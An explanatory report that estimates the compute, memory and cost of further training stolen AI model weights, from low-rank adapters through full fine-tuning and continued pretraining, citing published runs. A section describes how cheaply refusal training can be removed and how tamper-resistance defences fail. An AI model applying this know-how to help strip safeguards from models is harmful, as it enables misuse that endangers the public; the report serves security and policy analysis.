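# The compute needed to fine-tune or further train stolen AI model weights, and whether it can be detected

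## What does a thief hold, and how is the cost of further training measured?

A large language model is, for most practical purposes, a long list of learned numbers called parameters, or weights. A developer spends months of computing time finding good values for them and then saves them as files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor or stop its use. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, RAND researcher Sella Nevo said a thief would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimated training costs at the time were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra.

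A thief who has the files can run the model as it is to produce outputs, which engineers call inference, or extend it by training it further so that it does more than it did when it was stolen. Both need specialised chips, and extending the model can occupy a great many of them for weeks, so a cloud company or a government might notice. How likely that is depends first on how much computing each option takes. The estimates here come from training runs that developers have published on models they released or licensed, not from any actual theft, but the arithmetic is the same for a stolen copy.

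### What the files contain and what they lack

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It is a convenient inventory of what a developer holds, because the team released nearly everything it used. The largest model has 379 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, so its final weights fill 758 gigabytes. Across the six models, the team also published 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at successive points in training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Someone who stole only the final weights of a comparable closed model would not have the checkpoints, training data, logs or code.

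Of these missing items, the optimizer state is probably the easiest to do without. It is a running record of recent updates to each parameter, which the training software uses to set the next update. Halfway through pretraining its largest model, the K2 Team deliberately discarded it. The team restarted from the weights alone and gradually raised the learning rate, which governs the size of updates, over 1,000 steps. Those steps covered about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.2% of the whole run. The loss, a measure of prediction error, averaged 0.88 shortly before the restart and 1.10 just after it, but the team changed the data at the same point and cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. Training then continued normally for about 8 trillion tokens.

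A weight file doesn't include the training code, which is a somewhat larger loss. A thief could start from a public framework, such as the K2 Team's, but adapting it to an unfamiliar architecture takes real work. The file also lacks the data and training environments, which are harder to replace. A training environment is the task, tools and scoring program that a model practises with during reinforcement learning. In *K2-Horizon*, it might be a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, with a verifier to score the outcome.

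*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as a discrete digital artifact, with the techniques behind them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and what the staff know. However, the study notes that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods that went into them. For instance, the shapes of the arrays reveal the number of layers.

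Stolen weights do not come with the judgement needed to rescue a training run that is going wrong. During pretraining, the K2 Team saw the loss of its largest model jump from about 0.9 to about 18. Automatic restarts from a recent checkpoint kept running into new spikes, more than forty times in one stretch, and training recovered only after the run was rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. The model needed 40 of these deeper rollbacks in pretraining but only three in the next stage, which ran at a lower learning rate. Further training of a finished model looks more like that later stage, so a thief would probably face this problem less often.

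### The stages of training, and which checkpoint the thief took

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and most of its knowledge comes from this stage. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. The team then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, while lengthening the span of text the model can handle at once, a stage many developers call mid-training. Training an existing model later with the same objective, on a large new body of text, is usually called continued pretraining.

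Post-training turns the text predictor into something useful, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers or of tasks done well. In RL, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Developers choose how to order and mix the two methods. The K2 Team used RL to train five copies of its largest model, each in a different domain, then averaged them into one model in minutes. It finished with supervised fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens. Post-training took 13.3 days in total, including 4.7 days of RL.

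A developer's storage may therefore hold many versions of one model. The two that matter most are the base checkpoint, saved after pretraining, and the final checkpoint, saved after all post-training. The base checkpoint has the knowledge and continues text fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions or complete long tasks. A thief who wanted those abilities would have to pay for post-training. The final checkpoint already has them, including the gains from RL, along with any refusals that the developer trained in. For someone who only wants to run the model, the final checkpoint is more useful.

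The choice between the base model and the post-trained version is less clear for someone who wants to train the model further. A developer who has both may well start from the base. According to Featherless AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5* (2026), a hosting company's description of the model, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pretrain its earlier Kimi-K2-Base on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Starting from a post-trained version would make little sense with that much new data, because the new training would probably erase the effects of the post-training.

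RL gains, however, can carry forward into more RL. For two of its smaller models, with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, the K2 Team found that training in coding worked better from a checkpoint that had already gone through RL in mathematics than from one that had not. This may not hold for frontier models. The difference between base and final models is also shrinking. The K2 Team included transcripts of agents at work in mid-training, so even before post-training its checkpoints have an advantage over ordinary base models.

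### Counting operations

The unit of work is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or one multiplication. To process a token, a model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Running a model with N such parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training on a token costs more, because after this forward pass the software works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a widely used database of AI models, puts that backward pass at twice the cost of the forward one. The total is three times 2N, and so for D tokens:

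- running: FLOP ≈ 2 × N × D
- training: FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

These rules of thumb leave out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text being processed, so they underestimate the compute needed for very long documents. For RL, they cover only the training itself, and generating the rollouts takes additional compute.

Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which affects what N counts. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. N counts only the active parameters, meaning those used in the arithmetic for a given token. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because all the experts have to be loaded in case the next token needs them.

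From here on, the example model is Kimi K2.5. NVIDIA (2026) lists it as having 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and using 8 of its 384 experts for each token. AgentWiki, a reference wiki, gives a more precise total of 1.04 trillion for Kimi K2, the model that K2.5 is based on. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 2.1 terabytes. Running the model takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, and training it takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹.

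Models of very different sizes can need about the same compute per token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. The total rose to 688 billion parameters, while the number active for each token stayed at 33 billion. Processing a token therefore takes slightly more compute than on the worked model, even though the worked model has about 50% more parameters. The K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model has no experts and fits in 70 gigabytes, yet training it takes about as much arithmetic per token as training the trillion-parameter worked model.

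For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which has 23.6 billion active parameters, the 6N rule gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 2.7 × 10²³ for mid-training and 4.7 × 10²² for supervised fine-tuning. Excluding RL, pretraining accounts for 87% of the compute, and a thief of any checkpoint does not have to repeat it.

### From operations to chip-hours and dollars

FLOP counts become meaningful once they are in units of hardware. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. No real job reaches the peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis of what AI companies spend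 on computing, use a conversion that comes to this:

- H100-hours = FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = H100-hours × price per hour

Training the 32-billion-parameter example model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so the training needs about 180 H100-hours. Eight H100s, the number in a standard server, would provide that in less than a day, although full training of a model this size would not fit on one such server.

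Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and 5 to 20% for RL, where much of the time goes on generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI gives a higher range, 30 to 50%, as typical of large training runs. Denain and Wu went lower because the Chinese companies they studied were using the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. A thief with improvised hardware and no access to the original engineers might struggle to reach even Denain and Wu's range. At 15%, the same billion tokens would take 360 H100-hours.

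The utilization range for RL is even less certain. In their appendix, Denain and Wu put it at 1 to 10%, which would mean two to five times as many chip-hours as the range in their main text. The same uncertainty affects converting reported chip-hours to FLOP. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. In a 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI converted this to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilization, but warned that RL might differ. At 5 to 20% utilization, the same hours amount to between 2.5 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

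The dollar cost also depends on chip rental prices, which change. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which would put the billion-token job at $270 to $540. Those figures already look low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which introduced an index of H100 rental prices in 2026, reported a 40% rise in those prices. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 an hour at the cloud providers Lambda and Runpod and $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon. At those rates the job costs roughly $720 to $1,070. Chip-hours are a steadier measure than dollars, and more relevant to detection.

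These cost estimates assume a single run that works the first time. Developers spend far more on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. A thief who had to experiment in the same proportions would spend about four to ten times the cost of the run itself. The multiple is probably lower for someone following published recipes, as Denain and Wu expect of companies that trail the frontier, but their three data points do not establish this.

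### Models of other sizes

The worked example is simple to scale to another model whose size is public, because training compute per token is proportional to active parameters and memory is proportional to total parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the successor to the worked model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. It therefore needs 3.25 times the worked model's FLOP per token and, at equal precision, 2.7 times its memory.

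| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP to train on 1 billion tokens | H100-hours at 30% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 32B | 35 billion | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 180 | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 379 billion | 24 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 130 | *K2-Horizon* |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 180 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2.5 (worked model) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 180 | NVIDIA; AgentWiki |
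| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 580 | Moonshot AI |

The models most worth stealing are missing from the table because the leading closed developers do not disclose parameter counts, so outsiders can only infer them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. Li reasoned that a model has to store such facts and cannot work them out, so a model that knows more of them must be larger. Li fitted the relation between score and size on 93 open models and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. By these estimates, several closed models were plausibly larger than any open model of the time. The largest open model in Li's sample had 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has since exceeded that.

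The method's estimates have an error of about a factor of three in either direction, and Li treats the results for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds because a refusal looks the same as ignorance. Scores track total parameters better than active ones, so they give some idea of how much memory a stolen closed model would need but much less idea of N, the active parameter count used to estimate training compute. If a closed model had 320 billion active parameters, ten times the worked model's count, each billion tokens of training would take about 1,800 H100-hours, and every training estimate would be ten times the worked model's.

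## What can a low-rank adapter change, and what does it cost?

The least compute-intensive way to train a stolen model is to add a low-rank adapter, a small set of new parameters, and train only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method and gave it its usual name. On the worked model, a modest adapter job takes between one and a dozen H100-hours.

### How the method works

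Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns a list of numbers representing the current token into a new list. In Kimi K2.5, the main list has 7,168 numbers, according to Moonshot's model card. A square matrix that turns one such list into another has 7,168 × 7,168 weights, or about 51 million. Most of the model's matrices are narrower, but the same arithmetic applies.

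Full fine-tuning would adjust all 51 million. An adapter keeps the matrix W fixed and puts two thin matrices beside it. The first, A, squeezes the 7,168 numbers down to a handful, say 16. The second, B, expands those 16 back to 7,168. The model then adds the result, times a constant γ, to what the fixed matrix produces, so in effect the matrix becomes:

- W′ = W + γBA

The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and it limits the change to 16 independent directions, however long the training lasts. A and B have 16 × 7,168 weights each, so there are about 229,000 to train, 0.45% of the number in the original matrix. B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently without slowing the model, or keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on and off.

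The size of an adapter for the whole worked model would depend mainly on how it treats the experts, which hold most of the weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that works on fine-tuning, gave every expert its own adapter and divided the total rank by the number of experts active for each token. With a total rank of 16 and eight active experts, each expert in the worked model would get rank 2. The adapter would then have about 1.3 billion trained parameters, 0.12% of the model's total, and its file would take up roughly 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 2.1 terabytes for the model itself.

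### What it saves

An adapter mainly saves memory. For each parameter it updates, training software has to store a gradient, which records how the parameter should change, and the optimizer state, often at higher precision than the weights. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while training an adapter needs only slightly more than running it. The fixed weights still have to fit in memory, which limits the saving. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trained parameters but only three times less memory.

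Adapters save much less arithmetic, because every token still has to pass through the fixed weights. Full training takes 6N FLOP per token: 2N for the forward pass, 2N to carry the error signal back through the layers, and 2N to work out how each weight should change. An adapter avoids only the last 2N, so it still needs about 4N.

Thinking Machines calculates that, for a square matrix of width n, full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiply-and-add operations per token, while training an adapter of rank r takes 2n² + 6nr. At a width of 7,168 and a rank of 16, training the adapter takes 103 million operations, 67% of the 154 million for full fine-tuning. The adapter's own share, the 6nr term, is less than 1% of that 103 million, so a smaller adapter would barely reduce the compute.

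For the worked model, 4N is about 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 30% utilisation, training on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 novels, takes 1.2 H100-hours, and training on 100 million tokens takes 12. At the October 2026 list prices given earlier, the two jobs cost at most about $7 and $70, or twice that at 15% utilisation.

Fitting the model in memory is harder than supplying the compute for training. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill the memory of 26 H100s, so the job needs at least four standard eight-GPU servers. The 12 H100-hours of training would take about 22 minutes on those 32 chips, though setting up the software and recovering from failed attempts would probably take far longer. A thief who can already run the model at this precision has nearly all the hardware needed.

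### How adapters compare with full fine-tuning

Until recently it was unclear how much worse adapters perform than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model. The team varied the adapter's rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition, since a poor learning rate could make either method look worse than it is. On two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, high-rank adapters learned at the same rate per example as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss.

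To match full fine-tuning, the adapter had to cover the layers that hold most of the parameters, including the experts. Adapting only the attention matrices, which pass information between tokens, did clearly worse even with the same number of trained parameters, although the original paper had recommended it. Adapters also lost more performance than full fine-tuning when each update used a very large batch of examples. Low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset held more information than they could store.

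Thinking Machines found that in RL on three sets of mathematics problems, adapters matched full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. A small adapter is enough because each attempt yields very little information, at most one bit if it is graded only as right or wrong. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result, but did not test this.

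Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. They designed an adapter whose size can shrink to a single number, and used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school-level word problems. With 13 trained parameters, 26 bytes in all, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. On harder problems, the gains looked like this:

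| Trained parameters | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks | Share of the full fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 | 100% |

An update of 26 bytes seems too small to teach a model much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. The Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well. All the results are in mathematics. Still, larger models needed smaller updates, and Morris and colleagues expect that trillion-parameter models may be trainable for many tasks with a handful of parameters.

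None of this much reduces the compute needed for the training itself, since the model still has to generate its attempts and process them. But very small adapters make other training methods possible. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) compares RL with Bayesian optimisation, a kind of guided trial and error that in its usual form needs only scores from running the model, with no backward pass. This is practical only when there are few trainable parameters to search over, and an ordinary adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has 2.5 million at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32.

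Adapters and full fine-tuning can change a model in different ways even when they score the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that adapters introduce strong new directions into the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, which full fine-tuning does not produce. Adapters made models forget less of what they knew before, which is an advantage for a thief who wants one change and otherwise values the model as it is. The forgetting that did occur came largely from the intruder dimensions, which could build up if someone trained one adapter after another.

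### The cost of undoing refusal training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who wants to reverse this needs little compute. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. They gave each model a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only tampering that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Tampering could raise every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Adapters were almost as effective as full fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively.

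Larger models were no better protected in the range tested. In preliminary runs with adapters, Hossain and colleagues got scores of 0.86 from a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.93 from a 70-billion-parameter one. They did not test a trillion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a thief who trained a stolen model for an unrelated purpose might weaken its refusals by accident.

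The best evidence from inside a leading developer comes from OpenAI, whose researchers studied how badly gpt-oss-120b might be misused before releasing its weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while maintaining its performance on general benchmarks. They do not give the cost of that training.

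*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much compute and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Loading these models does require a lot of hardware, but someone who had managed to steal a frontier model would probably be well-resourced, and would need that hardware just to run it. Removing refusals takes little extra compute and has to be done only once, because anyone with the modified weights can copy them.

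### Can developers make weights that resist tampering?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards survive further training. Many change the finished model, for example by trying to erase dangerous knowledge (unlearning) or by training against simulated tampering. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds that the methods do much worse when other researchers test them, and that the best hold for only several hundred training steps (updates of the weights). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this assessment.

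Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences in the same way as the undefended models and found that none held up while leaving the model useful. For one of them, TAR, a version released by its inventors did somewhat better, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it got only about 18% on the knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended model. Some defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack. On one model, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score after tuning from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still pushed the score to at least 0.82.

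A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents that touched on dual-use biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not visibly harm other abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood.

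This is still a low barrier in compute terms, though. By the 6N rule, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 12 H100-hours. Updating all the weights of the worked model on the same number of tokens would take about 53 H100-hours, or $210 to $320. These are minimum figures, because the filtered models were still resistant after 300 million tokens. Casper and colleagues similarly observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data would be a serious obstacle. It may well be a bigger obstacle than compute.

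Evidence on how well filtering works as models get larger is mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), restoring the missing ability to a 1.8-billion-parameter model took 13 times as many tokens after the most thorough kind of filtering as after unlearning, and filtering's advantage grew with model size. But larger models also recovered the ability with a smaller share of their original pretraining compute. In *DETER* (2026), which uses medicine as the test subject, the developer filters the data and also suppresses the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining.

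Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and that no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science but does not make simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, more durable. Partial filtering may achieve little. Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect from OpenAI's having roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining.

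A stolen closed model may be less protected than a carefully prepared open one. The closed model's developer expected to keep control of the weights, so many of its safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and the power to ban accounts, are separate from the model and do not come with the stolen files.

### Where cheap training stops helping

Removing refusals gives a thief access to abilities the model already has. In the OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues also tested how much ability further training could add. They used OpenAI's own RL methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. At October 2026 list prices, $1 million buys about 170,000 to 250,000 H100-hours, more than ten thousand times the compute for the larger adapter job above.

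The model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because it stopped refusing requests and used a web browser better. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 security puzzles, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. It failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Several other methods added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the fine-tuned model did not reach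 the company's "High" risk level in either field.

OpenAI had an interest in this result because it was deciding whether to release the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that more pretraining might have added knowledge that RL could not. The pattern is still plausible, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL, and a little more in one field did not fix its general weaknesses. The same would be true of a stolen frontier model, but removing its refusals would expose much greater abilities.

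Adapters can also store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines cites earlier work suggesting that networks can hold about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. At those rates, the 1.3-billion-parameter adapter described above could absorb about 2.5 billion tokens, which is ample for a new writing style, a company's internal documents or a specialised coding language. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because a model can learn useful patterns without memorising its data.

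The training that developers use to raise general ability is far larger. The K2 Team's supervised fine-tuning alone covered about 330 billion tokens, and Moonshot's continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 covered about 15 trillion. Even at rank 512, the highest that Thinking Machines tried, an adapter for the worked model would hold only about 80 billion bits. RL requires an adapter to store far less information, so one might be enough for a large RL run, but the thief would still need the compute to generate and score the attempts. A thief who wanted a broadly better model would therefore have to do much more training, with or without an adapter.

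## What do full fine-tuning and continued pretraining cost?

When training updates every weight, the memory needed depends on the model's size and hardly at all on the length of training, while the compute grows with the number of tokens. Full fine-tuning of the worked model on 10 million tokens therefore needs more than 200 H100s, but only for about half a minute of arithmetic. Continued pretraining on a trillion tokens needs about the same memory but would take those chips more than a month.

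### Why updating every weight takes so much memory

As well as the weights, training software stores a gradient and optimizer state for every parameter it updates. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) sets out the usual count for Adam, the most common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates):

- 2 bytes for the weight itself, as used in the arithmetic
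- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, since many updates are too small to register in a two-byte number
- 4 bytes for a running average of recent gradients
- 4 bytes for a running average of their squares

That makes 16 bytes per parameter. For 1.04 trillion parameters, the total is 16.6 terabytes, which would fill 208 H100s, eight times as many as the weights alone. The same data would fit on about 118 of Nvidia's H200s or 87 of its B200s, which hold 141 and 192 gigabytes each according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Some software also keeps gradients at four bytes, which raises the total to 18 bytes per parameter, and *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), which describes an early system for training models too large for GPU memory, put it at 20.

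The mixture-of-experts design saves none of this, because any of the experts may need an update.

The 16 bytes also exclude activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which documents Nvidia's training software, gives a memory breakdown for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 685 billion parameters, on 256 chips. Each chip would need 199.5 gigabytes, including 131 for activations, but an H100 has only 80. The usual remedy is to discard activations and recompute them when needed, which can add about a third to the compute. The developers of A.X K2 did this in every layer, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*.

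Even without activations, the DeepSeek-V3 layout uses 68.5 gigabytes per chip. Over 256 chips that is about 26 bytes per parameter, presumably so high because many chips hold duplicate copies of the parts outside the experts. So 208 chips is closer to the minimum for the standard recipe than to a comfortable number. This fits Moonshot's own practice. *Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot splits the model's layers into 16 groups and spreads each layer's experts over 16 chips, and that the setup works on any multiple of 32 servers. InfoQ (2025) reports eight GPUs per server for the earlier Kimi K2, so the smallest such cluster has 256 chips.

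### How far the memory can shrink

Most of the 16 bytes are there for precision, much of which turns out to be unnecessary. Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FlashOptim*, store each weight as a two-byte number plus a one-byte correction, and compress the two running averages to one byte each. With two-byte gradients, the total falls to 7 bytes per weight, or 5 if the software applies each gradient as soon as it is computed and then frees the memory. They measured no loss of quality and no slowdown. But their fine-tuning test used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which differs greatly in size and design from a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

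Large pretraining runs have used milder memory savings. The A.X K2 developers stored the optimizer's two running averages at two bytes each instead of four throughout pretraining, which took about 70 days on 512 B200s. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pretrained its model with a variant of Muon, an optimizer that needs only one running average. Either change cuts the standard count by about 4 bytes per parameter.

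| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Worked model, terabytes | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, for running | 2 | 2.1 | 26 |
| Standard recipe | 16 | 16.6 | 208 |
| Half-size averages, or only one average | 12 | 12.5 | 156 |
| FlashOptim | 7 | 7.3 | 91 |
| FlashOptim, freeing gradients at once | 5 | 5.2 | 65 |

These figures all leave out activations.

Another approach, offloading, keeps the training state in the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory, and copies each layer to the GPU only when it is needed. *MegaTrain* (2026) presents a system that can train models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU this way. In *OOM* (2026), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four H100s, using about 1.7 terabytes of server memory. MegaTrain ran out of memory with the same model on the same server.

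Offloading makes training slow. The four chips processed about 10,900 tokens per second, a utilisation of roughly 17% by the 6N rule. At that rate, a billion tokens would take about a day and a trillion would take almost three years, even though the model has less than a third of the worked model's active parameters. Offloading therefore makes short jobs possible for people with few GPUs but helps very little with long ones.

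At the same ratio, the model in the worked example would also need about 15 terabytes of server memory. That is about seven servers like the one Yang and colleagues used, but their system runs on only one. *MegaTrain* suggests adding solid-state drives as another layer of storage to reach a trillion parameters, but only as future work.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples usually takes millions of tokens for a narrow skill and billions for a general assistant. At 30% utilisation, training the worked model takes 1.8 H100-hours for 10 million tokens and 1,800 H100-hours for 10 billion. The larger job costs about $7,200 to $10,700 at the October 2026 list prices given earlier, roughly 50% more than with an adapter.

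Fine-tuning smaller models can still take substantial compute if the training examples are long. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the model for three passes over the data, on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, took 16 GPUs about 15 hours, or about 240 GPU-hours.

If the thief compressed the weights before taking them, the copy may also need recovery training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) used 1 billion tokens for this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They recommend putting a forensic watermark in the weights as a defence.

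### Continued pretraining

Giving a model a large body of new knowledge usually takes hundreds of billions of tokens or more. For 1 trillion tokens on the worked model, the arithmetic is:

- 6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP
- 1.9 × 10²³ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 3,600) ≈ 180,000 H100-hours

That is 29 days on 256 chips, and it costs about $720,000 to $1.07 million at the October 2026 prices. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the thief would be adding about 6% to its pretraining data. Moonshot then used 15 trillion more tokens to turn K2 into K2.5, and matching that would take about 2.7 million H100-hours, or $11 million to $16 million.

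A utilisation of 30% may be too high here. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a peak of 31% for a model its developers trained from scratch on Nvidia's older A100 chips. At 21%, the trillion-token run would need about 250,000 H100-hours.

### A documented case: Gnani.AI's Indian-language model

In October 2026 the Indian company Gnani.AI published *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), an unusually full account of extending another company's model. The team started from the base checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia, and tried to improve it in eight Indian languages without losing its English. The result has 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active, about a tenth of the worked model's active count. The team used H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, so the hours compare directly.

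| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting an enlarged vocabulary | 3 billion | 139 | 0.3% |
| Continued pretraining, broad phase | 974 billion | 25,147 | 47% |
| Continued pretraining, higher-quality data | 195 billion | 4,988 | 9% |
| Continued pretraining, long documents | 100 billion | 4,977 | 9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, all stages kept | – | 17,205 | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning, released run | – | 763 | 1.4% |
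| Compressing the finished model to 8 bits | – | 8 | under 0.1% |

The total is about 53,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $210,000 to $320,000 at the H100 prices used here. It would take less than nine days on 256 chips, the number the team used for pretraining and fine-tuning.

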